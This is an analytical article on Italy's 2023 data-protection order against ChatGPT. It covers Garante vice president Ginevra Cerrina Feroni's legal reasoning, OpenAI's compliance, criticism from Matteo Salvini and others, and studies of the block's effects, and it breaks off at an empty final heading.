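# Ginevra Cerrina Feroni's defence of Italy's 2023 ChatGPT block

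## What did the Garante order, and what was Cerrina Feroni's part in it?

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), ordered OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there the next day and brought it back on 28 April, after making changes the authority had demanded. A four-member board leads the Garante, which is independent of the government. The Garante's vice president, Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, has defended this kind of action as applying existing European law, against critics who included Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini.

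Cerrina Feroni is a professor of constitutional law at the University of Florence. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Parliament, elected her to the Garante's board in July 2020, according to a conference biography, Womentech's *Ginevra Cerrina Feroni*. Her colleagues in 2023 were the president, Pasquale Stanzione, and two ordinary members, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. Scorza resigned around the start of 2026, and that July Stanzione was still asking Parliament to fill the seat, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Privacy*. Garante Privacy's most recent annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), lists Cerrina Feroni as vice president.

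### The law behind the order

The Garante enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable person, such as a phone number or a sentence about a named person on a web page. "Processing" covers nearly anything an organisation can do with such information, from collecting it to training a model on it.

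Under the GDPR, an organisation may process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Three of them come up in the ChatGPT case: the person's consent, a contract with the person that the organisation could not carry out without the data, and legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if the person's rights do not outweigh the organisation's interest. Even with a legal basis, the organisation must tell people what it does with their data and keep the data accurate, and children get extra protection. Article 58(2)(f) allows a national authority that finds a breach to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", and Stanzione used that power on 30 March.

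Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally takes the lead against it when it operates across the Union. OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, only a designated representative. Lucio Scudiero, a lawyer writing in the newspaper Il Foglio, pointed out that any of the 27 national authorities could therefore copy Italy without coordinating with the others. Scudiero (2023), in *La sfida di ChatGPT per adempiere alle richieste del Garante*, hoped they would not, because he thought a cross-border problem needed a common answer.

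### The four grounds

The order, which circulates in English as Garante Privacy's *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), is short. Stanzione set out four findings and listed five GDPR articles that OpenAI had breached, without saying which finding went with which article. Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023) gives the subject of each article, which makes it fairly easy to match them to the findings.

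OpenAI did not tell ChatGPT's users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with those data. The relevant provision is Article 13 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to inform people when it collects data from them. This fits the users well, but it fits less well for the much larger group who had never opened ChatGPT but whose names appeared in text that OpenAI gathered from the internet. Article 14, which Stanzione did not cite, covers data obtained from other sources.

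The Garante found that OpenAI had "no appropriate legal basis" under Article 6 for collecting personal data and using them to train its algorithms. This finding has the widest reach, because a company can fix a missing notice by writing one, but without a legal basis it should not have processed the data at all. The Garante itself ranked the finding above the lack of information, introducing it with "more importantly" in the English press release, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces. The press release is also more cautious than the order, stating only that there "appears" to be no legal basis.

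**Inaccurate output.** ChatGPT's output about people did not always match the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate personal data. Accuracy is a general principle in Article 5. The Garante's press release cited tests that had confirmed the problem, but Stanzione's order gave no example. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy*, called this a novel legal hurdle for generative models, which regularly produce false information.

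OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13, but the company did not check users' ages, so a younger child could sign up and get answers unsuited to their development. Article 8 sets conditions for a child's consent to online services. Scudiero noted that under the Italian rules the threshold should have been at least 14, though he thought this mattered little while nobody had a satisfactory way to check a child's age online. The Garante had already faced this problem in early 2021, when it issued a similar order against TikTok and lifted it once the company promised stronger age checks.

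The remaining article, Article 25, covers data protection by design and by default and isn't tied to any single finding. The Garante most likely meant that OpenAI should have built safeguards, including an age check, into the service before releasing it.

A data breach first drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *March 20 ChatGPT outage* that a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The Garante mentioned the breach in its announcement of 31 March, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). It said in the decision that closed the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024), that its inquiry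 began with press reports of the bug.

Yet the order does not mention the breach. Stanzione referred only to "numerous media reports" about the service, and none of his four findings concerns security. The breach therefore explains the order's timing but not its legal basis. This probably helped the Garante, since OpenAI had patched the bug within days, leaving little for an order based on it to stop.

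### One signature, then the board

Stanzione signed the measure alone, as Article 5(8) of the Garante's internal regulation allows the president to do when a matter is too urgent to convene the board in time. Such a measure loses effect from the day it was adopted unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, which must take place within thirty days.

Some Italian lawyers objected to this from the start. On 2 April, Carlo Blengino complained in a mailing-list message, which Benedetto (2023) quoted in reply, that the reasons for such extraordinary urgency were unknown and did not appear in the order. He was right about the text. Stanzione declared that the conditions for acting alone existed "on the basis of the foregoing", meaning the four findings, but did not explain why three colleagues could not have met first. The practices he described were also not new in the last week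 of March, as ChatGPT had been open to the public since the previous year.

The board ratified the order on 8 April, nine days after Stanzione signed it. The ratification date comes from the board's next decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). On 8 April, AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023) reported an extraordinary session of the Garante and named all four members, including Cerrina Feroni. It described the session as a first look at two documents from OpenAI and did not mention the ratification. Together, the two sources make it very likely that she took part in ratifying the order. Neither reports a vote, so they do not show whether the board was unanimous.

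The record is clearer for 11 April, when the official text lists her as present as the board set the terms on which ChatGPT could return. Stanzione was again the central figure, this time as rapporteur, the member who presents a case to the board for decision. Cerrina Feroni was therefore one of four people who shared responsibility for the order, but she did not issue it.

### What OpenAI had to do, and what it did

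Under the order, OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy as soon as it received the document, and to report within 20 days on the steps it had taken. (Meyer gave 20 days as the deadline for complying, but it was the deadline for reporting.) Stanzione did not tell OpenAI to block a website, despite the many headlines about Italy banning ChatGPT. If OpenAI had defied the order, it could have been fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, and Italian law adds a criminal penalty.

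OpenAI made that choice and told its Italian users that it had disabled ChatGPT "at the request of the Italian Garante", according to Telangana Today's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT for users in Italy* (2023). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI would "of course defer", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023). Altman and a company spokesperson both said that OpenAI was complying with privacy law.

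The order left little choice about the chat service itself, because ChatGPT cannot answer somebody in Italy without processing what that person types. Scudiero therefore read the order as requiring, in practice, that the interface disappear from the country. A defender of the Garante can fairly say that it limited data processing and did not outlaw a technology, but the loss of the service was foreseeable.

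In another respect, the block fell short of the order. OpenAI's training data still included data about people in Italy, and a user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about somebody in Milan. Meyer noticed this at the time and found it unclear whether the Garante wanted that stopped too. Stanzione's wording covers all the personal data of people in Italy, which suggests that it did. The board did not address this in the terms it set on 11 April.

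### The conditions of 11 April

OpenAI offered on 3 April to meet the Garante, and the board spoke with its executives by video two days later. In letters of 6 and 7 April, the company promised to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order. The board agreed only to suspend it, after OpenAI had met the first seven of nine conditions, and set a deadline of 30 April for those seven. The table pairs each condition with what OpenAI reported doing, as Garante Privacy later summarised it.

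| | Condition | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how and why it processes data for training, and what their rights are | Published a privacy policy covering training |
| 2 | Give people in Italy, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data obtained from third parties | Added an online form and an email address for objections and deletion requests |
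| 3 | Give them a tool to correct false personal data in ChatGPT's output or, if that is technically impossible, to have the data erased | Said it was still researching correction; accepted requests through the same form and by email |
| 4 | Show the notice before registration, and to existing users at their first return | Put links on the home, login and registration pages; showed existing users a pop-up window |
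| 5 | Stop relying on contract as the legal basis for training on users' data; choose consent or legitimate interest | Chose legitimate interest |
| 6 | If it chose legitimate interest, let users object to training on their data | Added an opt-out form |
| 7 | Add an age gate that excludes minors on the basis of the age they declare | Asked new users for a date of birth and refused those under 13; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
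| 8 | Submit a plan for real age verification by 31 May and start implementing it by 30 September | Named an outside provider, Yoti, on 29 September |
| 9 | Run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante | Ran newspaper notices and an interview without prior agreement |

Condition 5 is a considerable retreat from the order, or at least a change of method. On 30 March the Garante had found that training had no appropriate legal basis. Twelve days later it told OpenAI to choose between two, and OpenAI chose the one that does not require consent. The board did not approve that choice in advance, and in its press release of 12 April, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT*, the authority kept the power to review it. The condition covers only users' data. For non-users whose data OpenAI had gathered, the board demanded a way to object but did not name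 a legal basis.

Because a language model holds no file on each person that an engineer could correct, the board's condition 3 accepts deletion as a substitute for correcting inaccurate data. OpenAI could offer only further research and a channel for requests, so the accuracy problem the board had found was still largely unresolved when the service returned.

OpenAI's age gate was looser than the board's wording. Condition 7 refers to excluding minors, and according to the press release, users would have to declare that they were over 18. OpenAI let in minors aged 13 or over if they confirmed that they had a parent's permission. Any child could also enter a false date of birth, which is presumably why the board asked separately for age verification in condition 8.

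### The return of the service

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and it reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, four weeks after the order. The board had asked for tools for people connecting from Italy "at least". According to the Garante's statement, carried in ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT*, OpenAI made its additional information available to users and non-users across Europe, and in some cases outside it.

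The Garante's inquiry continued after ChatGPT returned to Italy, although the headline of the Associated Press report, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023), made the matter sound settled. The authority welcomed the "steps forward" but announced that it would continue the inquiry, partly through a task force of the European Data Protection Board, where national authorities coordinate. It also still wanted age verification and the information campaign, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* pointed out.

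The campaign went badly. On 15 May OpenAI placed notices in the newspapers La Repubblica and La Stampa and pointed to an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Three days later the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed the content with it. In June it judged the company's further plans below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo. Age verification also moved slowly. OpenAI sent a list of possible methods at the end of May, and the Garante replied that choosing one was the company's job. The Yoti system that OpenAI proposed in September let users either verify their age with an identity document or have it estimated from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years.

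The inquiry that Stanzione had opened ran until 2 November 2024, when the board adopted the decision that led to a fine. Cerrina Feroni was the rapporteur for that decision.

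## How does she justify enforcing the law against an AI developer?

Cerrina Feroni published her views on AI and data protection before Stanzione signed the order, in a 2022 preface and a February 2023 essay. Neither mentions ChatGPT. We found no interview, article or speech from April 2023 onwards in which she discusses the ChatGPT case, so the argument for the order given here is partly reconstructed from those two earlier texts.

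### The preface and the essay

*Il Garante per la protezione dei dati personali come Garante dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* is Cerrina Feroni's preface to a book on digital ethics, and its title calls the Garante the guarantor of artificial intelligence. She gives no date, but she places the fine against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, in "March of this year". Garante Privacy (2025) dates that decision to 10 February 2022, and the Garante presumably announced it the following month. She therefore wrote the preface in 2022, very probably before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November.

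Cerrina Feroni (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale e ruolo della protezione dei dati personali*, repeats the central claim of her preface almost word for word. She argues that, whatever the final text of the AI Act (the EU's law on AI, then still a draft), nobody could set aside the principles of the GDPR, because AI "feeds on data", and on personal data in particular. She adds that nobody could deny the data protection authorities a central role. The essay began as a talk at the Chamber of Deputies on 20 January 2023, at the launch of a 2022 book by F. Lazzini that appears to be the one she had prefaced. The news site Key4biz published the essay on 14 February, six weeks before the order.

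In the preface she goes further and calls the Garante the natural supervisor for the AI Act in Italy, with more relevant knowledge than any other authority, existing or new. In the essay she is more tentative, asking whether data protection authorities should do the job or whether somebody has a better proposal, and warning that splitting it among several authorities could produce different rules in different sectors. In both texts she is arguing on behalf of her own institution, and every case the Garante brings against an AI company strengthens its claim that it is already the AI regulator. This is a reason to look closely at the cases she relies on, though it doesn't make her legal argument wrong.

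### The harms that concern her

She argues mostly from past decisions. Clearview had collected more than 10 billion images from the public web and built biometric profiles from them, including profiles of people in Italy, and the Garante fined it €20 million. The food delivery company Deliveroo paid €2.5 million over its treatment of about 8,000 riders. It recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds, kept the routes for six months, and assigned work with an algorithm that the Garante found opaque and potentially discriminatory. A university used software to flag suspicious behaviour during remote exams without getting students' consent to use their biometric data or properly explaining how the software worked. The health ministry wanted to profile every patient in the country by chronic illness and income, and the Garante objected that no law authorised this.

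In nearly all of these cases an organisation uses a machine to watch, sort or score people who cannot see how it works. Of the GDPR's provisions, she relies most on Article 22, the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Her examples are a mortgage, an insurance policy and a medical diagnosis.

This fits ChatGPT awkwardly, because the chatbot was not making decisions such as who got a mortgage, and Stanzione did not cite Article 22 in the order. One of his main complaints, that ChatGPT produced false information about people, hardly features in her texts. She comes closest in a passing remark about using impact assessments to contain the unpredictability of algorithms' answers. Her concern for children is easier to document. In the preface she describes an inquiry into a plan to give secondary school students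 reputation scores, and the Garante's website links to her article on deadly TikTok challenges and "the tied hands of the law".

Her best parallel is Clearview. Like OpenAI, it was an American company that had gathered material about people from the open web, and the Garante applied European law to it. But Clearview kept a searchable database of faces, whereas a language model has no entry for each person.

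The Garante also let many of the systems she describes go ahead on conditions. In 2013 it approved an income-estimating tool for the tax authorities after defining safeguards. In 2016 it let a bank analyse customers' behaviour on its website to detect identity theft, provided the bank collected only what it needed. She writes in the essay that the Garante had banned advertising screens that estimated the age, sex and expression of passers-by, but according to her own footnote it found such a system lawful if the operator met certain requirements. None of the cases she describes is an emergency stop to a service already in wide public use. The 2021 order against TikTok came closer, but she leaves it out. Her texts therefore support the conditions of 11 April better than they support the order of 30 March.

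### What she asks of developers

She mainly demands that developers protect personal data from the moment they start designing a system. Article 25 of the GDPR requires this under the name "data protection by design", and she calls it "almost constitutional". She means that it makes respect for rights a basic requirement of how algorithms are built and run, and that it extends constitutional rights to digital life. Stanzione cited the same article in the order six weeks later, which is the clearest link between the order and her essay.

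The law requires less than she describes. She supports her reading with Recital 78, but this explanatory passage in the GDPR's preamble says only that developers should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account. Article 25 itself binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and lets it consider the cost and the state of the art. The difference between developer and controller matters little for OpenAI, because the company both trained the model and ran the service.

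Her cases also imply that developers need a legal basis before processing starts, an impact assessment in advance, and an explanation that the people affected can understand. She wants the public and businesses to benefit from AI and doesn't ask developers to stop building it. She says regulators should avoid "superfluous obstacles to innovation".

Cerrina Feroni warned that the GDPR and the AI Act together could be too much regulation. The draft AI Act defined AI so broadly that it included statistical methods, and most of the areas it classed as high-risk, such as health, education and immigration, involve personal data. Companies could therefore have to assess the same risks twice. She expected data protection law to prevail in most of these areas, which would leave the Garante in charge and might not reassure a developer worried about having too many regulators.

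### Her public record on ChatGPT

A conference programme lists her in a session on 18 April 2023, while ChatGPT was still offline in Italy, but no text of her remarks has turned up. She may well have written about ChatGPT in the press, since the International Association of Privacy Professionals describes her as a regular columnist for several national newspapers. The only surviving documents from the case with her name on them are the conditions of 11 April and the decision of November 2024, for which she was rapporteur. Both are the work of the whole board, so they cannot be treated as a statement of her personal views.

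### The argument, premise by premise

A defence of the order along her lines needs four premises. She states some of them, and the rest are reconstructions.

| Premise | Does she state it? |
|---|---|
| Data protection is a fundamental right under the EU Charter | She treats it as a fundamental right; the appeal to the Charter is reconstructed |
| Training a model on personal data is processing, so the GDPR already covers it | Reconstructed from her remark that AI feeds on personal data |
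| A new technology earns no exemption | Partly: she argues that existing law already governs AI |
| The authority must act without waiting for an AI law | Reconstructed from her praise for timely intervention |

The premise that data protection is a fundamental right is true, since Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects personal data. But this leaves open how much weight the right carries against others. The Charter also protects the freedom to receive information (Article 11) and to conduct a business (Article 16), and it requires any limit on these freedoms to be proportionate. The law article *ChatGPT, dati e identità personale* gives particular attention to the balance between data protection, free expression and economic freedom.

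Cerrina Feroni offers no method for striking that balance. When she mentions proportionality, in the 2016 bank case, she applies it to what the bank may collect, not to what the Garante may order. The EU's Court of Justice gives her some support in its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, which held that a person's data protection rights generally override both a search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding information about that person. But that case concerned links that appeared in a search for one man's name, and Google stayed online throughout. The judgment is good authority for making OpenAI accept objections from individuals, but much weaker authority for an order that, in practice, cut off the service for everyone in Italy.

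The premise that developing an AI model involves processing personal data is strong for both data collection and training, because the GDPR defines processing broadly. The GDPR isn't limited to conventional databases, and the Garante had already applied it to web scraping in the Clearview case.

The trained model, which consists of numerical weights, is a harder case. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities have to judge each case (cited in Chiara, 2025, a law-journal report on the OpenAI decision). The Garante had issued its order more than twenty months earlier, while an important part of the question was still open.

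The order also raised a practical problem because it covered people in Italy, and an engineer can't reliably pick them out of, say, an archive of American newspapers. The law clearly covers what goes into a model and what it outputs about a named person, but some of the law's remedies, such as correction, depend on there being a record that somebody can find and edit.

**No exemption for new technology.** Cerrina Feroni writes in the preface that "technology is neutral" and that its use makes it good or bad. This moral claim is different from technological neutrality, the legal principle that the same rules apply whatever technique a company uses. Stanzione stated the legal principle in an earlier interview, which SaronnoNews (2023) quoted on 1 April, saying that the GDPR can keep adapting because it relies more on principles than on detailed rules.

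She herself supports the premise by pointing out that the Garante was applying data protection law to algorithms even before the GDPR took effect. She adds in the essay that applying the right principles for AI is a bigger problem than identifying them. That is a considerable concession, because most of what the Garante and OpenAI had to work out in April 2023 was how to apply them.

Diurni and Riccio, in *ChatGPT: Challenges and Legal Issues in Advanced Conversational AI*, think the Italian case instead showed that existing regulation was inadequate. They want more flexible rules that focus on transparency, risk assessment and explainability. This is a good argument for changing the law, but it doesn't show that the old law had stopped applying. The GDPR contains no exception for new products, and an authority cannot invent one, so the premise holds. Its drawback is that developers may learn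 what a broad principle requires of them only when an authority decides their case.

When the essay appeared, EU institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, and Cerrina Feroni did not expect a compromise text for several months. In the preface, she praises the Garante's timely action against private companies for preventing much worse consequences. This suggests that she would favour acting early, though she does not write that the Garante should act in the meantime.

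The law supports her on the basic point. Article 57 of the GDPR requires each authority to monitor and enforce the regulation, and a pending bill does not suspend that duty. Nor would the AI Act have released OpenAI from the GDPR. She predicted in the preface that the two sets of rules would be separate and cumulative. Cappai (2025), in *Protezione dei dati personali e intelligenza artificiale*, reads the final text in much the same way, with its security requirements for AI systems adding to those of the GDPR rather than replacing them. Stanzione (2024), in *Indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, told a parliamentary committee that the AI Act is based partly on the EU treaty article on data protection and borrows from the GDPR.

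But the Garante's duty to enforce the law did not require it to issue an emergency order. It could have started with questions, a warning or an order to comply by a set date. In the case of the student reputation scores, which involved children and an algorithm, it gave the organisation 30 days to explain itself, and she reports this with evident approval. This is the weakest step in her argument, because she doesn't explain in either text why OpenAI should have had less time.

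A possible explanation is that a small authority cannot investigate a large foreign company quickly, so a provisional stop protects people in the meantime. She told Il Sussidiario in late 2024 that the Garante was badly understaffed for the problems it faced. But she was discussing illegally compiled files on politicians and others, and did not connect the point to ChatGPT. In the same interview she called for an end to emergency thinking about data security.

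### Her position in 2025 and 2026

No text of hers on AI from 2025 or 2026 has turned up, so the main evidence is her participation in the board's decisions. She attended the meeting of 30 January 2025 at which the board adopted Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), an order against the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek. This time the Garante first asked the companies for information, giving them 20 days from 28 January to answer questions that included what data they had used for training and how they informed people whose data they had scraped from the web. It imposed the block two days later, after they replied that European law did not apply to them. Her attendance does not show how she voted, but the decision is consistent with the position in her essay.

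Her hopes for the Garante's role fared worse. In July 2024 Stanzione was still claiming the governance of AI for the authority, as Business24 (2024) reported. A month later Cerrina Feroni sat on the board that adopted Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), its opinion on the government's AI bill. But in Law 132 of 2025, Parliament gave the main supervisory tasks to the Agency for Digital Italy and the National Cybersecurity Agency, and left the Garante its powers over personal data. On 14 July 2026 she took part in adopting Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion on a draft decree that deals with the national authorities' powers under the AI Act.

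## How does the defence answer Salvini and those who called Italy hostile to technology?

Matteo Salvini attacked the order on Instagram on 2 April 2023, two days after ChatGPT went offline. He was deputy prime minister, transport minister and leader of the League, a party in the governing coalition. He called the decision "disproportionate", and "hypocritical" because "privacy issues concern practically all online services", according to a Reuters report on the website of the radio station Hit 96.7. He thought the block could harm Italian business and innovation. He wrote that regulators and legislators should cooperate internationally to control new technology, but that it "cannot be blocked".

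Salvini returned to the subject that Tuesday at the Foreign Press Association in Rome. He said that young people, companies and start-ups had been using ChatGPT for work, and that without it Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. He argued that if only one of the 27 EU countries had acted, either the other 26 were "distracted, tolerant and uninterested" or there had been "too much zeal", as Al-Sibai quotes him in *Italy's Deputy Prime Minister Furious His Regulators Banned ChatGPT*.

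### Who answered him

No reply from Cerrina Feroni to Salvini has been found in Italian or English. The answers below come from the Garante as an institution, her colleagues on its board, and outsiders who supported it.

Finyear's *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban* reports that on 6 April, after its board's video call with OpenAI, the Garante said it had no intention of putting a brake on AI, but that the rules protecting Italian and European citizens' data mattered. This is at most an indirect reply to Salvini, since the Garante was describing the talks.

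Agostino Ghiglia came closer to answering the call for international rules. He told Reuters that the board had tried ChatGPT and "realised it was not compliant with EU data privacy rules". He said new AI legislation was years away, and "that's why we decided to act swiftly" (Pollina and Mukherjee, *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban*). Ghiglia stated openly what readers have to infer from Cerrina Feroni's defence, that the authority should not wait for an AI law. He was right about the timing, as the AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024. But this explains only why the Garante used the GDPR, not why Stanzione could not have put questions to OpenAI first.

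The accusation of hypocrisy is fairly easy to answer. Pollina and Mukherjee note that the Garante was also the first authority to ban the AI chatbot Replika, to fine Clearview and to restrict TikTok in Europe. Ghiglia announced a wide review of other generative AI services and said the Garante was looking for three AI advisers. With 144 staff, it could not pursue every online service at once. Even if other companies were breaking the same rules, the Garante would have reason to act against them too, not to leave OpenAI alone.

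### Hostility to the market and to innovation

The broadest attack came from EPICENTER, a network of European think tanks that promotes free markets. Its *ChatGPT Vs Italy* (2023) called the block "another example of the country's institutional anti-market stance" and tied it to decades of stagnant productivity. The paper also grouped Italy with Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Syria.

EPICENTER's best evidence is an interview that Stanzione gave to the newspaper Corriere della Sera. He said that "we cannot accept forms of extractive capitalism", that sacrificing rights to the market was incompatible with Italy's constitutional principles, and that Italy should look for a middle way between American liberalism and Chinese sovereignty. EPICENTER inferred that an independent authority was intervening in the economy based on its president's opinions, which would make investors nervous.

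The text of the order doesn't support that inference. In it, Stanzione cited five GDPR articles and made no argument about capitalism. The comparison with dictatorships is even weaker, because Italy's deputy prime minister was publicly demanding the service's return and had no power to bring it back. But the interview didn't help the Garante. If the defence is that the authority merely applied the law, its president should probably not have presented the case as a choice between economic systems.

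Fontana and Toniolo report in *Italy is leading the fight against AI—and could prompt EU-wide action* that several Italian researchers and entrepreneurs launched a petition to bring ChatGPT back and update the rules on AI, and that people were comparing Italy's restrictions to Luddite policies elsewhere. In ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts*, Andy Patel, a researcher at the security company WithSecure, called the block an "overreaction" and argued that each organisation, not the country, should decide what its employees may type into a chatbot. Such policies can protect an employer's secrets, but they do not protect people whose data OpenAI collected from the web.

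Two of Fontana and Toniolo's interviewees rejected the idea that the GDPR was too old to regulate systems like ChatGPT, though neither was defending the emergency procedure. Vincenzo Tiani, a data protection expert, attributed most of the criticism to "intellectual laziness". He conceded that nobody had such systems in mind when the GDPR was written, but said that it sets out principles and the company must prove it has respected them. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was helping to write the AI Act, said that national authorities could interpret the GDPR effectively and that the new law would keep the GDPR as the rule, with very few exceptions.

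Cerrina Feroni's defence that the Garante only applied the GDPR is a good answer to the charge of hostility. The duties to inform people and to have a legal basis apply to a supermarket's loyalty scheme as much as to a language model. An authority that wanted to keep chatbots out of Italy would also hardly have let ChatGPT back after four weeks in return for notices, forms and a weak age gate, with OpenAI relying on legitimate interest as its legal basis.

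### What the block cost, and whether it worked

Salvini's prediction of economic harm can be checked, at least for programmers. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 users of the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. ChatGPT stayed available in Austria and France, so a change seen only in Italy was probably due to the block. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered.

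In that number, "output" means releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish for others to install. On an average day only 2.4% of the users published one, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Total activity and the other measures of output showed no significant change. Of the 16 estimates of the block's effect in the main results, only this one is statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

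The two economists then replaced the paper with a new one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. Experienced developers' overall output did not change, though they did slightly less routine work such as debugging. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to show any output in the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose. This may be because ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that they were slow to notice and fix. The study covers less than a week of the block. It also measures the loss of one chatbot rather than of AI in general, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout.

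By contrast, a later study, *Beyond Code* (2025), compared open-source developers in Italy with a matched group elsewhere and found that the Italian developers' productivity was 6.4% lower during the block. After ChatGPT returned, their productivity was not significantly different from before the block. Together, the studies suggest a small, temporary loss for some programmers, or possibly no loss. They don't cover translators, students or start-ups that had built a product on ChatGPT, so Salvini may have been right about some businesses, but there is no sign of the lasting gap he feared.

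Many people got around the block. In *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, Oreste Pollicino, a constitutional lawyer at Bocconi University, and Giovanni De Gregorio of the Católica Global School of Law mention reports of a 400% surge in downloads of VPNs, tools that make a user appear to be in another country. They give no source for the figure. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a significant rise in the use of such tools, based on Google searches and on traffic through the anonymity network Tor. In their second, they called this evidence tentative.

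The fullest study of public reaction comes from Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*. They collected Italian posts on X, formerly Twitter, that mentioned ChatGPT between 24 March and 4 May, and kept the 15,005 that also contained one of ten terms such as "privacy", "ban" or "VPN". A language model then rated the tone of each post:

| Tone | Week before | During the block | Week after |
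|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 34% | 61% | 36% |
| Neutral | 49% | 28% | 35% |
| Positive | 17% | 11% | 29% |

The tone of a post is a poor guide to its author's opinion of the Garante, because somebody angry at OpenAI for misusing data would also count as negative. The search terms also favoured people who were discussing the block. Two of the researchers therefore read a random sample of 750 posts and found 152 that gave an argument about the intervention, 100 against it and 52 in favour. The critics mostly called it authoritarian (25 posts), complained that Italy was falling behind (22), or thought it pointless because other companies already had everyone's data (22), an argument close to Salvini's charge of hypocrisy. But the most common argument, with 28 posts, was concern for privacy and security. The sample also included 17 posts explaining how to use a VPN and 14 from people who said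 they were using one. X users aren't representative of Italians, and the researchers warn against generalising from one case and a small, subjectively coded sample.

All this supports calling the block "unpopular" more than "ineffective". VPNs partly defeated the order if its aim was to stop OpenAI from processing the data of everyone in Italy, but if the aim was to make OpenAI change its practices, it achieved a good deal within a month. Stanzione took the second view when he presented the Garante's annual report to Parliament in July 2023, claiming that interventions such as the one on ChatGPT had steered generative AI in a direction compatible with protecting the person, according to Daily Compass' *Intelligenza artificiale rischi per la privacy*. His claim is too generous, because OpenAI gave people notices and ways to object but still could not correct false statements about them. Luca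 Megale blames the law itself, arguing that an outdated GDPR keeps such measures from achieving their goals. If he is right, the problem lies in the same GDPR that the Garante says it was only applying.

### One country out of 27

Pollicino and De Gregorio share Salvini's concern about Italy acting alone, though they put it more carefully. Data protection law lets each national authority react to new AI systems, so European regulation could fragment if authorities respond differently. Mezza (2023), who was sympathetic to the Garante, had a similar worry. In *La solitudine del Garante*, he wrote that one country's data protection office could not civilise the digital world alone, and he wanted journalists, doctors, lawyers and universities to negotiate how these systems work.

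A writer in Univr Magazine, the University of Verona's magazine, reversed Salvini's argument, saying that the Garante had simply applied a European regulation and that the puzzle was why other countries had not yet followed. AP's *OpenAI to offer remedies to resolve Italy's ChatGPT ban* reported that by 6 April the Irish authority was asking Italy about the basis for its action and the French authority was investigating two complaints. Fontana and Toniolo write that Germany was the only country to distance itself from Italy. On 13 April the European Data Protection Board announced a task force on ChatGPT, which Orlando (2023) describes as a consequence of the Italian order.

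The other 26 EU countries were not all "distracted". They may just have been slower, a possibility Salvini left out. The GDPR allowed Italy to act alone, since OpenAI had no lead authority in the EU, but it did not require Italy to act first and coordinate two weeks later. Stanzione could have taken the matter to the other authorities before signing the order, and the quick creation of the task force suggests they would have listened.

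### Was a softer measure available?

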